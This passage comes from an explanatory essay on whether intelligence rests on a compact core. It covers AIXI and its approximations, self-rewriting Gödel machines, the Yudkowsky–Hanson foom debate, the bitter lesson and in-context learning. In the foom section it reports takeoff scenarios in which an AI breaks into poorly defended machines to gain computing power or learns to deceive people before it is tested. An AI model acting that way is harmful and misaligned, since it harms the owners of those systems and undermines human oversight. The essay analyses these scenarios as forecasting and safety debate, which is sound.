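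The search would take about 1.07 billion seconds, or 34 years, to find a 30-bit program that runs in one second. For a 40-bit program, it would take about 35,000 years. Thirty bits is less than four characters of ordinary text. Karpathy's 200-line program for training a language model would take thousands of bits even when compressed, and the slowdown factor would have hundreds of digits. Theorists call the method optimal because the slowdown doesn't grow with the size of the problem, but the slowdown still makes all except the shortest solutions impractical to find.

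Even so, a search through programs can succeed where a search through moves fails. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* reports that planners in 2002 tended to fail at the Tower of Hanoi with more than 15 discs, because the puzzle needs so many moves. But a very short program can solve it for any number of discs by calling itself to move the smaller stacks. Jürgen Schmidhuber's solver, a version of Levin search that reuses code from earlier solutions, learned such a program after solving some simpler tasks. GPS had needed a person to rank the discs and never got better at the puzzle.

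Hutter also found an algorithm that avoids multiplying the running time by 2ᴸ. It starts from an exact specification of a problem. It spends 10% of its time looking for proofs that some program meets the specification within a certain time limit, 10% calculating these limits for the given input, and 80% running the program with the shortest limit found so far. On large inputs, it takes about five times as long as the fastest program that provably meets the specification, provided the time limit is easy to calculate.

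For example, mathematicians know ways to multiply large matrices in fewer steps than the standard method, and there may be even faster ones that nobody has discovered. If so, and if the required proof exists, Hutter's algorithm would eventually find and use them. But the number of possible proofs doubles with each extra bit of length, and Hutter's formula allows more than 10³⁰⁰ steps for finding a 1,000-bit proof. This search time is added to the running time rather than multiplying it, but it is still far too long to be practical.

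### The AIXI equation

A predictor only watches, while an agent also affects what happens next. In each cycle, AIXI performs an action *a* and receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*. The reward is a number, and AIXI's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. It doesn't know the rules of its environment, and assumes only that they are computable. At time *t*, it chooses this action:

> argmax(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] Σ(q) 2⁻ᴸ

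The round brackets show what each operation ranges over. The equation is easiest to read from right to left:

- Σ(q) 2⁻ᴸ adds up the weights of programs that could be the environment. A program *q*, of length *L*, counts only if it would produce everything AIXI has observed so far and then one particular imagined future, given AIXI's past actions and the actions it is considering.
- [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] is the total reward in that imagined future, which extends *m* cycles beyond the present one.
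- Each Σ(or) adds up the results for all possible observations and rewards in one cycle. AIXI can't choose these, so it weights each possibility by how likely the programs make it.
- Each max(a) assumes that AIXI will choose the best action in a later cycle, once it has seen what happened before.
- argmax(aₜ) picks the present action with the highest total. AIXI performs it, sees the result and repeats the whole calculation.

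Suppose an agent has two buttons. The left one has always given a reward of 1, and the agent has never tried the right one. Two programs fit this history, and in both the left button keeps giving 1. In the first, which is 3 bits long, the right button gives 0. In the second, which is 5 bits long, it gives 3. The programs' weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 80% and 20% of the total.

If only one press remains, the right button is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on average, so AIXI presses the left one, which gives 1. If three presses remain, pressing left each time earns 3. Trying the right button first earns 9 if that button gives 3 per press and 2 if it gives nothing, which is 3.4 on average, so AIXI tries it. The equation contains no separate rule for exploring, and AIXI explores whenever doing so raises its expected total reward.

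### What AIXI's optimality depends on

AIXI's predictions about the results of its own actions become accurate, much as predictions do in Solomonoff's theory. But AIXI may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently.

We can add a third program to the example, in which the left button pays 1 and a single press of the right button ends all rewards forever. On an ordinary reference machine, this program would probably be longer than the first two. But somebody could choose a machine on which it is only one bit long, which gives it a weight of 1/2, or 16/21 of the total. Trying the right button is then never worth the risk, however many presses remain. Pressing the left button doesn't change the programs' relative weights, because all three predict that it pays 1. So AIXI will press the left button forever, even if the right button would have paid 3.

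In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved a general version of this result. For any computable behaviour, there is a reference machine that makes AIXI stick to that behaviour unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. They call the resulting weights a *dogmatic prior*. For instance, if an agent earns a reward of 1 for every bit it predicts correctly, AIXI with a dogmatic prior could keep getting only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random.

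A bad reference machine harms Solomonoff's predictor much less than it harms AIXI, because the predictor makes only a fixed number of extra mistakes. It sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so it corrects its errors. AIXI has to act to get the evidence it needs, and a dogmatic prior stops it from taking those actions.

The result also undermines the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. Shane Legg and Hutter had defined intelligence as expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses the same reference machine as AIXI. If the test uses a different machine, AIXI's score can be close to the lowest possible, and an agent that does nothing can come close to the highest.

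Hutter had also proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that the same is true of every agent, because for any behaviour, some environment rewards exactly that behaviour and punishes any departure from it.

The reference machines in these proofs are contrived, and a designer is unlikely to choose one by accident. But nobody has found a principled way to exclude them. Requiring short translation programs between the chosen machine and an ordinary one might not be enough, because a dogmatic machine's translation programs can be short if the behaviour it enforces is simple. The requirement also doesn't specify which machine counts as ordinary.

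Extra exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability given by its weight, and acts for a while as though it were true. Another agent, BayesExp, eventually does about as well on average as its situation allows, whichever machine it uses. But Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp has to try actions it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. It could also fall into an inescapable trap and still meet the standard, because no agent could do better there. Exploration can't make up for a bad prior in an environment where mistakes are irreversible.

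Besides depending on the choice of machine, AIXI isn't computable. Hutter therefore designed AIXI*tl*, which is at least as good as any agent whose program has at most *l* bits and takes at most time *t* per cycle. Each decision takes time on the order of *t* × 2ˡ. If *l* is 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, and *t* is a millionth of a second, one decision takes about 40 million billion years.

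### An approximation that runs

Joel Veness, Kee Siong Ng and three colleagues, including Hutter, built an agent that runs on an ordinary workstation. It replaces both computationally demanding parts of the equation, using *context tree weighting* instead of the sum over all programs and *Monte Carlo tree search* instead of examining every possible future.

The agent encodes its whole history as bits and predicts the next observation one bit at a time. Its hypotheses are *prediction suffix trees*, which use the last few bits of history to give a probability for the next one. One tree might use only the previous bit, while another might also use the bit before it, but only when the previous bit was 0. Each tree learns its probabilities by counting. If a 1 has followed a certain pattern nine times out of nine, the estimated probability of another 1 is (9 + ½)/(9 + 1), or 95%.

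Simpler trees start with more weight, as in the universal prior. With two bits of history there are five possible trees. The one that uses no history has a weight of 1/2, and the other four have 1/8 each. With six bits there are about 210 billion trees. The agent used at least 32 bits in every test, which makes far too many trees to evaluate one by one.

Context tree weighting gets the same answer by storing counts for all the patterns in a single large tree. At each branching point, it averages the probability of the data if the next earlier bit makes no difference and the probability if it does. Working back through the branches gives the exact average over all the trees, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of bits of history. The method learns quickly when the pattern is simple. After eight predictions of an alternating sequence, the data are 70 times as probable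 under a tree that looks at the previous bit as under one that ignores it.

To choose an action, the agent uses these predictions to simulate possible futures. In the cheese maze, a mouse looking for cheese has 4 possible actions and 16 possible observations per cycle. Looking 8 cycles ahead would mean examining about 280 trillion futures, even without counting different rewards. Monte Carlo tree search samples a few hundred or a few thousand of them. Each simulation favours actions that have done well so far, with a bonus for those rarely tried. When it reaches a situation that earlier simulations haven't reached, it continues with random actions up to the horizon. It then uses the total reward to update the average reward for every action along the way.

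The table lists what the agent needed to get nearly optimal results. It had to learn each task from its observations and rewards alone, without knowing the rules.

| Task | What the agent had to do | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | Find the goal among four cells that all look the same | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 |
| Cheese maze | Find cheese while sensing only the adjacent walls | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 |
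| Tiger | Listen for a tiger behind one of two doors and open the other | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Extended tiger | Do the same, but listen sitting down and stand up before opening a door | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 |
| 4 × 4 grid | Reach one corner without any information about position | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Beat an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Exploit an opponent who repeats rock after winning with it | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
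| Kuhn poker | Play three-card poker against a theoretically perfect opponent | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |

On all of these tasks, the agent did at least as well as two rival general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, and sometimes much better. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) describes an earlier version that played rock-paper-scissors optimally within a million cycles, while Active-LZ still fell short after 100 million.

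The results are impressive for one program with no knowledge of any of the games, but the tasks are tiny and some of the learning was very slow. In tic-tac-toe, the agent's main difficulty was learning not to play in occupied squares. The experiments also test planning only weakly. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a simpler method that chose only the first action carefully, the results hardly changed except in rock-paper-scissors and in the extended tiger task, where the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97.

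A version of Pac-Man was much harder, with about 10⁶⁰ states. The agent moved around a 17 × 17 maze with four ghosts, but received only 16 bits of information per cycle. These covered adjacent walls, ghosts and food in line of sight, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill was active. The agent earned 10 points for each piece of food and 100 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for getting caught by a ghost.

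*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* plots runs of up to 250,000 cycles, in which the agent improved with both more experience and more simulations. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. Its memory and planning were severely limited. Its predictions used 96 bits of history at 26 bits per cycle, which covers fewer than four past moves, and it looked only four moves ahead.

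### What the approximation gave up

AIXI considers every possible program, while this agent considers only suffix trees over its recent history. Suppose a light flashes once every thousand cycles and nothing else happens. A very short program can predict each flash by counting to a thousand, but a suffix tree that uses only the last 96 bits can't, because those bits are the same just before a flash as they are hundreds of cycles earlier. Veness and colleagues proved that their prediction method works well if the next observation depends only on a fixed number of recent cycles, but many simple environments don't meet this condition.

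Suffix trees also generalise poorly. They treat each distinct pattern of bits as a separate case, so they may need data on a huge number of patterns when observations are complicated. Veness and colleagues wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real-world images or sound.

The agent also could not explore the way AIXI does, because that would have required looking too far ahead. Instead, it chose actions at random, almost always at first and less often later. Although AIXI is a general equation, the researchers adjusted the program for each task, setting how often it acted randomly, how many bits of history it used and how far it looked ahead.

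In 2013, researchers at DeepMind reported a neural network that learned to play Atari video games from the images on the screen. By 2015, a team that included Veness and David Silver, who had both worked on the AIXI approximation, had extended the work to 49 games. The program used the same network design and settings for every game and trained on each for about 38 days of playing time. On 29 of the games, its score was more than 75% of a professional games tester's.

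The Pac-Man agent received 16 bits at a time, while the Atari program received 28,224 numbers describing four successive images. The Atari program could learn useful visual features, such as a ball or an enemy, instead of treating every new image as a separate case. But it was further from AIXI in other ways, because it didn't average over many hypotheses, model the game or plan ahead. It only estimated how much reward would follow each action. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) brings a similar approach back into the theory by applying universal prediction to future reward instead of to the whole environment. Other researchers later trained neural networks to imitate universal prediction.

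The Atari program did badly in games where a player had to make many correct moves before earning any points, because random exploration almost never found the right sequence. The program also trained a separate set of weights for each game. The results are good evidence that one short learning procedure can produce many skills, but not that those skills share a core.

### Machines that rewrite themselves

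AIXI's method of learning never changes, but *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements. The program starts with a formal description of its hardware, its code and its goal. It searches for a proof that a particular change would serve the goal better than continuing to search, and makes the change as soon as it finds one. If the description is accurate, the program never makes a change that it would have been better off postponing.

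A Gödel machine could in principle start small and turn itself into something much better, which Soar can't do. But it's rarely possible to prove that a change to a complicated program will help in an uncertain world. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a practical version wasn't feasible until powerful language-model agents appeared.

The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces proof with testing. It keeps an archive of coding agents, each of which uses a language model to write software. In each round, it selects agents from the archive and has them modify their own code. It then tests the new versions on programming tasks and adds those that still work to the archive. It keeps agents that aren't the best so far because they may lead to better ones later. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor that guides its search by how well an agent's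 descendants perform.

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change its own procedure for selecting agents and maintaining the archive, although some later systems can edit the way they make improvements. It also doesn't guarantee that a change is an improvement, since a modified agent could do better on the tests and worse elsewhere. The procedure is short, but it depends on a language model that can already program, so its success is poor evidence that a small self-improving mechanism could become capable without a large store of knowledge.

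### Paying with computation or with knowledge

*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) says that finding a good practical approximation of AIXI was still an open problem twenty years after Hutter introduced the theory. Faster computers alone are unlikely to solve it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that brute-force versions would need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence. This is because the number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit of length.

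A better programming language can make Levin search much faster. If new built-in instructions shorten a solution from 30 bits to 10, the slowdown factor falls from about a billion to about a thousand. When Schmidhuber's solver worked on the Tower of Hanoi, its language included such instructions, for moving a disc and for swapping the roles of two pegs. A person chose them, much as a person chose the problem space for GPS.

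AIXI therefore shows that a definition of general intelligence can be very compact once someone has chosen a reference machine, but not that a working system can be. Without knowledge of its environment, AIXI needs an impossible amount of computation to be general. Knowledge would reduce that amount, but it has to enter through the prior, and the equation doesn't specify where a good prior comes from.

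## One insight or many: the forecasts made from 2008 on

In late 2008 two bloggers drew opposite lessons from this history. Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that then hoped to build a self-improving AI. He expected a few deep insights into thinking in general to produce a sudden leap in ability. Robin Hanson, an economist, expected gradual progress from many tools and a lot of knowledge, spread across many companies. They argued on the blog Overcoming Bias and debated live in June 2011, and a book collected the exchange in 2013, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

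Yudkowsky and Hanson both admired Lenat but disagreed about which half of his career to learn from. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving program anyone had built, and that Lenat had wasted his time on Cyc. Hanson replied that anyone who rated EURISKO so highly should take seriously Lenat's own conclusion from it, that programs learn slowly because they know so little.

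### The case for a sudden leap

Yudkowsky (2008), in *What I Think, If Not Why*, holds that intelligence is the ability to learn many things, not knowledge of them. This ability comes mostly from a mind's architecture, and good architecture comes mostly from deep insights. His example was the Bayes net, a diagram of what causes what, with probabilities attached. It lets a program reason from effects back to causes in any subject. A mind built on enough such insights would need less data and computation than a human brain, and Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run one about as clever as a person's.

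*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) adds evidence from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brain anatomy and share most of their DNA, yet only humans build cities. Perhaps general intelligence has a threshold, and a few final changes took our ancestors past it. Yudkowsky says the comparison only "lightly suggests" a threshold, because the two lines have been separate long enough to accumulate many changes.

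The largest part of Yudkowsky's argument concerns feedback. If a fixed team of people adds *m* units of ability to a program every year, its ability rises in a straight line. If the program does the work itself and gets faster as it improves, each year's gain depends on its current ability, *y*. In the simplest case dy/dt = *my*, and ability grows exponentially. He expected real self-improvement either to fizzle out, because each improvement led to too few others, or to run away within weeks or hours, an outcome he called "FOOM". He thought steady growth at a pace people could follow was unlikely, because it would require diminishing returns of just the right strength.

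A commenter objected that the equation allows any speed between slow and fast. If *m* is 0.1 per year, ability doubles about every seven years, and if *m* is 10, it doubles every 25 days. Diminishing returns don't have to be finely tuned to produce gradual growth. If the yearly gain is the square root of current ability, a program that starts at 1 reaches 36 after ten years, without stalling or exploding. Another reader had asked how Yudkowsky could rule out gradual growth without making quantitative predictions. He answered that the speeds humans would find comfortable are a small part of all possible speeds, so an AI would probably improve either more slowly or more quickly than that. But that is a claim about the size of *m*, which he didn't try to estimate. He thought there were too many complications for any calculation and kept to qualitative predictions.

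Hardware was a complication, because a slowly improving AI might suddenly obtain 10,000 times as much computing power by renting it or breaking into poorly defended machines. Even if this made the AI improve only ten times as fast, fifty years of planned improvements would take five. Yudkowsky also expected the gains to stay within one system, because different AIs would store their knowledge too differently to trade much of it.

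### The case for many small gains

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) argues that the dispute comes down to how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into general thinking are. For one team to take over, its first insight would have to let its AI find the next one faster than all the other teams put together. After a few such rounds, the AI would also have to learn the world's specific knowledge faster than everyone else combined. Hanson lists six pieces of evidence that Yudkowsky offered for large insights and answers each.

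| Yudkowsky's evidence | Hanson's answer |
|---|---|
| People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others | Clever people may have children together, abilities may support one another, or brains may differ in some overall chemical resource |
| Human reasoning has many specific failings | Every mind trades accuracy for speed and cost, and cheaper computing will buy accuracy without a new insight |
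| Humans dominate chimpanzees | Language let humans accumulate culture, which pays off only once there is enough of it |
| Chimpanzees can't work as scientists | Many people can't either, and nobody thinks they lack a special architecture |
| The invention of science sped up many fields | Science needed enough people in contact with each other, and brains stayed the same |
| Researchers who aim at general AI concentrate on architecture | They are a small group, and most AI researchers collect small insights |

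Hanson argued first from economics. Studies of innovation find that most of its value comes from many small improvements. Widely useful inventions are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them, and nothing is more widely useful than intelligence. Growth sped up after the arrival of humans, farming and industry, but none of them brought an immediate leap. Older AI researchers told him that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones, and that successes tended to come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. Hanson did expect superintelligent machines, but he thought their abilities would come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources".

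The comparison with chimpanzees can't settle much because it is a single case that both men could explain. Hanson's explanation is incomplete, since a brain has to be able to learn a language before it can benefit from culture. His economic evidence covers far more cases, but few are inventions that could help invent their own successors, which was the possibility in dispute.

Safety researchers care about the answer because it affects how much warning people would get. If a few insights are enough to produce a compact core, an AI could become much better at many things at once, including deceiving people or breaking into computers, before anyone had tested it for those skills. The team that built it might also be far ahead by the time others noticed. If ability depends on many tools and a lot of content, dangerous skills should appear more gradually and in several places, and people should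 see weaker systems fail first. Neither pattern is certain, though. A compact core could need too much computing power to run quickly, and a company with enough computing power could build up many separate skills fast.

### AlphaGo Zero and the bitter lesson

In 2017 DeepMind produced AlphaGo Zero, a program that both men treated as a test case. It learned the board game Go without studying human games. A single neural network suggested moves for each position and estimated who would win. A search used these suggestions to look ahead, and usually found better moves than the network's first guess. Training then adjusted the network so that its suggestions came closer to the moves the search had chosen and its estimates came closer to the actual results, which improved the next search. After three days of playing against itself, the program was superhuman.

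Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, points out that the program AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and improved as a result. The need for such knowledge was supposed to hold back rapid gains. The program was also simpler than its predecessor, which had used separate networks to choose moves and judge positions. Yudkowsky admitted that progress had been faster than he would have bet.

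Hanson answered that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most real software combines such tools in complicated ways, and its designers spend most of their effort managing the complexity. One new tool is poor evidence that no more will be needed. Measuring how complicated the broadest systems turn out to be would provide better evidence.

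Hanson was right that the case could prove little. AlphaGo Zero had an exact simulator of its world, since the rules of Go are complete and a computer can play millions of games, and the trained network played only Go. But the program was good evidence that a short learning procedure could replace a large body of expert knowledge in at least one hard domain.

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, found the same pattern across seventy years of AI. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued roughly as follows:

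1. The cost of computing falls exponentially, so far more of it becomes available within a few years of any project's start.
2. Researchers usually plan as if their computers will stay the same, which makes human knowledge look like the best way to improve a program.
3. Adding that knowledge helps at first, but then progress levels off, partly because the program has become too complicated to make good use of more computing power.
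4. Search and learning continue to improve as computing power grows, so they win in the end.

The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same pattern appeared in Go about twenty years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

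These cases support the idea of a compact learner, because search and learning are short procedures that work in many domains, but they aren't evidence that what a system learns is compact. Sutton's own view on this was close to the accumulated picture. He called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and wanted researchers to build in only the methods for discovering them.

The lesson also has exceptions within Sutton's examples. The vision networks he praised used convolution, which applies the same small detector at every point in an image. This builds in the human insight that a cat looks much the same on the left of a picture as on the right. All four fields also had either a simulator that was easy to run or plenty of recorded data, so they are weaker evidence about tasks where experience is scarce.

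### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence if computing power and data can produce it. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it started with, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go in three days of training, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years.

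The formal version uses the length of the shortest program, as Solomonoff's theory does. The *generalisation difficulty* of a task is the share of its shortest solution that the best short program for the training examples leaves unexplained. *Priors* are the share of the solution that the system contained at the start. *Experience* is the useful information the system received while learning. The score for each task is proportional to the generalisation difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience.

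Suppose two systems start with priors of 0.2 and reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.5. One received 0.3 units of experience and scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3), or 1. The other needed 2.3 units and scores 0.5/(0.2 + 2.3), or 0.2. The first is five times as intelligent on this task, although a test of skill alone would rank them equal. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because the length of the shortest program isn't computable.

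Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, a program that started with ten thousand finished skills would get little credit for them, because they all count as priors. The definition suits the search for a core in this respect, but it measures what a learner achieves, and an efficient learner might still be large. Chollet also restricted the tasks to those that matter to people, and did not claim that one system could be efficient at everything.

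### Later arguments for a core

By 2023 language models could do many things that nobody had programmed, and people who still expected a core of intelligence had to explain how it related to these abilities. Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI safety, argued that general intelligence is a planning algorithm that can use any new concept as soon as the mind forms it. An adult who has just learned the rules of tic-tac-toe can work out that the centre square is valuable before playing a game, but the AIXI approximation needed 500,000 cycles of play to do well against an opponent who moved at random.

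Ruthenis thought such an algorithm would be worth having only in a mind that already had a rich model of the world. A simple mind would do better with narrow tricks, so neither small neural networks nor most animals would develop the general method. A critic replied that planners that can work with any model, such as AIXI, already exist and have helped far less than better content has. On this view, humans outdo other animals because language let them accumulate concepts. Both explanations predict that a system will look unimpressive until it has a lot of content, so they are hard to tell apart. They differ on whether its ability should then rise abruptly.

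Steven Byrnes expects a fairly simple core but doubts that language models have it. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he points to the human brain, which learns from much less data than they do and whose learning method has to fit in the genome. Once researchers understand that method well enough to produce anything impressive, he thinks they may need at most about 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence. A reader suggested that reinforcement learning on a language model's written reasoning might produce the core without anyone designing it, much as evolution had. Byrnes answered that people had designed every successful large-scale learning algorithm so far, and that blind search had at most chosen a few settings. He partly allowed for another route, in which language models do the research and deliberately design the new algorithm.

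Karpathy expects to find the core in a language model, once researchers have removed most of its memorised facts. He told Patel that in twenty years a model with only a billion parameters might think well enough for a very productive conversation, and would look up facts it lacked. He argues that much internet text is rubbish, and that today's models use many of their parameters to compress it. His forecast is unusually easy to test because it gives a size and a date.

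In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, argues that the core of intelligence comes before language. In his view, brains start with an architecture for modelling the world, predicting the effects of actions and choosing those with the best expected results. Mice have it too, though their brains are about a thousand times smaller than ours and they have no text to learn from. Tenenbaum and his colleagues use a language model mainly as a translator. If told that Ann beat Bob at tennis, the model might write a line of code stating that Ann played better in that match. A separate program would then use the rules of probability to update its estimates of how good both players are.

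Tenenbaum cites the uneven performance of language models as evidence against relying on them alone. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 100% on the AIME, a very hard contest for high school students, but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. These results are stronger evidence against the idea that mathematics is a single skill than against the method used to train the model, since more training may narrow such gaps. Tenenbaum concedes that his own approach has so far run only at small scales.

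Poggio and Gabrieli (2026), in *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, look for the compact part in the world and in the process of learning. They propose two principles. *Sparse compositionality* means that useful functions consist of simpler functions, each with only a few inputs. Suppose a quantity depends on eight things, each with ten possible values. A full table would have 100 million entries, but if the quantity can be built by combining two values at a time, seven tables of 100 entries each are enough. *Genericity*, which they describe as more conjectural, means that a learner working on a real problem gets useful hints early on, so that small adjustments lead towards a solution.

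If they are right, this would explain why one short training method works on speech, images and proteins. The trained model could still be large, because a function made of small pieces can need billions of them, and the pieces that recognise faces may be no use for chemistry.

### How the forecasts have done

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written about fifteen years after the debate began, scores predictions by which man's followers would have been more surprised by what happened. It gives Hanson a small lead overall. Several of the main disagreements can now be scored again using events since the review.

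Today's language models combine one network design, the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, with many later changes. In *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, Toner argues that companies have changed the architecture and the ways they gather data, and added reasoning and agents, rather than simply enlarging the first GPT model of 2018. But she argues that they have stayed on the same branch of a tree of possible technologies. A short list of major additions might include further training on example answers and human ratings, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and the use of outside tools, each of which involved many smaller changes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to a hundred little things.

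Both men can claim that this record supports them, depending on how finely one counts insights. An experiment by Karpathy gives a rough idea of how much ideas contributed over a longer period, compared with data and computation. He took a network that Yann LeCun had trained to read handwritten digits in 1989 and applied 33 years of better algorithms to it, which quickly cut its errors by about half. To go further, he needed more data and more computation. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

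Hanson did better on data and computing. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times the number of words a child hears by the age of thirteen. According to the same review, the computing power used for the largest training runs doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020. That is an increase of about 65,000 times. Somebody who expected a human-level mind to fit on a 1996 desktop would not have predicted this. However, Yudkowsky's claim was about a well-designed mind, and people may not have designed one yet. He had also written that a single project could get what it needed from "a huge pool of e-data", which is a fair description of how companies use the internet.

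Hanson was wrong about the form the content would take. He thought serious AI projects would want to import Cyc's hand-written knowledge, but they had no use for it. He also expected broad ability to need complicated combinations of specialised tools, but a single network trained by a simple procedure could write essays, translate and program. Yudkowsky later said that reality had gone further in his direction than he had argued, because so little architectural complexity was needed. This is Yudkowsky's best result in the debate, but it concerns the system that learns rather than what it learns. The learned weights are an enormous store, which is close to what Hanson meant by content.

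Hanson was also right that improvements to one AI would spread to others. Yudkowsky had expected them to be of little use elsewhere. Nearly everyone adopted the transformer, so improving it for text often helps with speech and images too. People can also average the weights of two models trained from the same starting model and get one that works. OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length in September 2024, and by January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had published a comparable one along with its method.

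Some leading companies are ahead of others, but who had the main idea doesn't explain the gaps. Google researchers invented the transformer, yet OpenAI was the first to scale it up and turn it into a popular product, and Google had to hurry to catch up. In 2026 the publication Transformer still described Google as a distant third in the race. No insight has yet given its discoverer the kind of lead that Yudkowsky feared. But only a few very rich companies are competing, which doesn't closely match Hanson's picture of gains shared across a whole economy either.

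It is harder to judge whether progress has jumped. In single fields, it sometimes has. Go programs, as Yudkowsky noted in 2017, went from posing no threat to professionals to being far stronger than any of them within two years, without rewriting themselves. Ability across many fields at once has grown over years, as companies used more computing power and data, and no single system has moved far ahead of all the others within weeks.

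Smooth overall growth is only moderate evidence against a jump, because an average over many tests can rise steadily while ability in one field rises sharply. The feedback central to Yudkowsky's argument may also grow stronger, since the heads of leading AI companies openly intend to build recursively self-improving AI, as Transformer reports.

The absence of a sudden, general leap so far doesn't refute the original forecast either. Yudkowsky expected the real takeoff to come when an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook, and he allowed that it might take two years. He later acknowledged that he had not expected AI to become so capable before self-improvement played much part. He concluded that AI might remain impressive but short of superintelligence for a while.

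## Whether training yields a universal learner, 2020 to 2026

In 2020 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its input, an ability called in-context learning that nobody had programmed. Several researchers who had worked on AIXI, including Hutter and Veness, have since developed a possible explanation. A network trained on enough different kinds of sequence may come to approximate Solomonoff's universal predictor, which considers every program that fits the data and gives shorter ones more weight. If so, ordinary training could produce a general learner that theorists had defined but had not been able to build.

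### From prediction error to a Bayesian mixture

Suppose a network trains on a million sequences of coin tosses. A fair coin produced 750,000 of them, and a biased coin that lands heads 80% of the time produced the other 250,000. The data doesn't show which coin produced each sequence. About 93,750 of the fair sequences begin with three heads, and so do about 128,000 of the biased ones. Across these 221,750 sequences, the next toss is heads about 67% of the time. Training penalises bad predictions, so the network does best if it gives heads a probability of about 67% after three heads.

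Bayes' rule gives the same number. The calculation starts with a 25% chance that the coin is biased, updates that chance after each toss, and averages the two coins' predictions, weighted by how probable each coin now is.

| Tosses so far | Chance that the coin is biased | Chance that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 57.5% |
| H | 35% | 60% |
| HH | 46% | 64% |
| HHH | 58% | 67% |
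| HHHT | 35% | 61% |

A perfectly trained network would make the predictions in the last column without being given a description of the two coins. Its predictions change with the input while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), a review from Google DeepMind, applies this reasoning to any collection of tasks. The network with the lowest possible average loss is a Bayesian mixture, which weights each task by its share of the training data.

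As is usual for language models, a model that gives probability *p* to the next symbol has a loss of log₂(1/*p*) bits. On a task that makes up a share *w* of the training data, the mixture's total expected loss is at most log₂(1/*w*) bits more than that of a predictor that uses the task's true probabilities from the start. For the biased coin, this bound is 2 bits, however long the sequence. If the tasks were all possible programs, with shorter ones more common in the right proportion, the mixture would be Solomonoff's predictor.

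All this assumes that the network can represent the mixture and that training finds it, and real models fall short. In the example, a fourth head would raise the prediction from 67% to 71%, and a tail would lower it to 61%. Their average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 67% again. Any Bayesian predictor has this property when the order of the data doesn't matter, but Falck and colleagues found that large language models systematically violate it. According to the review, this doesn't refute the theory, which describes only perfectly trained networks. That answer is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test on real networks.

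Even a perfect mixture need not be a compact core, because the list of tasks can be very long even though Bayes' rule is short. A network could match the ideal by holding ten thousand separate skills and using the input to choose among them, much as Delfi chose among its 17 planners. A task absent from the training data would get no weight, so no prompt could make the network perform it.

### Networks trained on random programs

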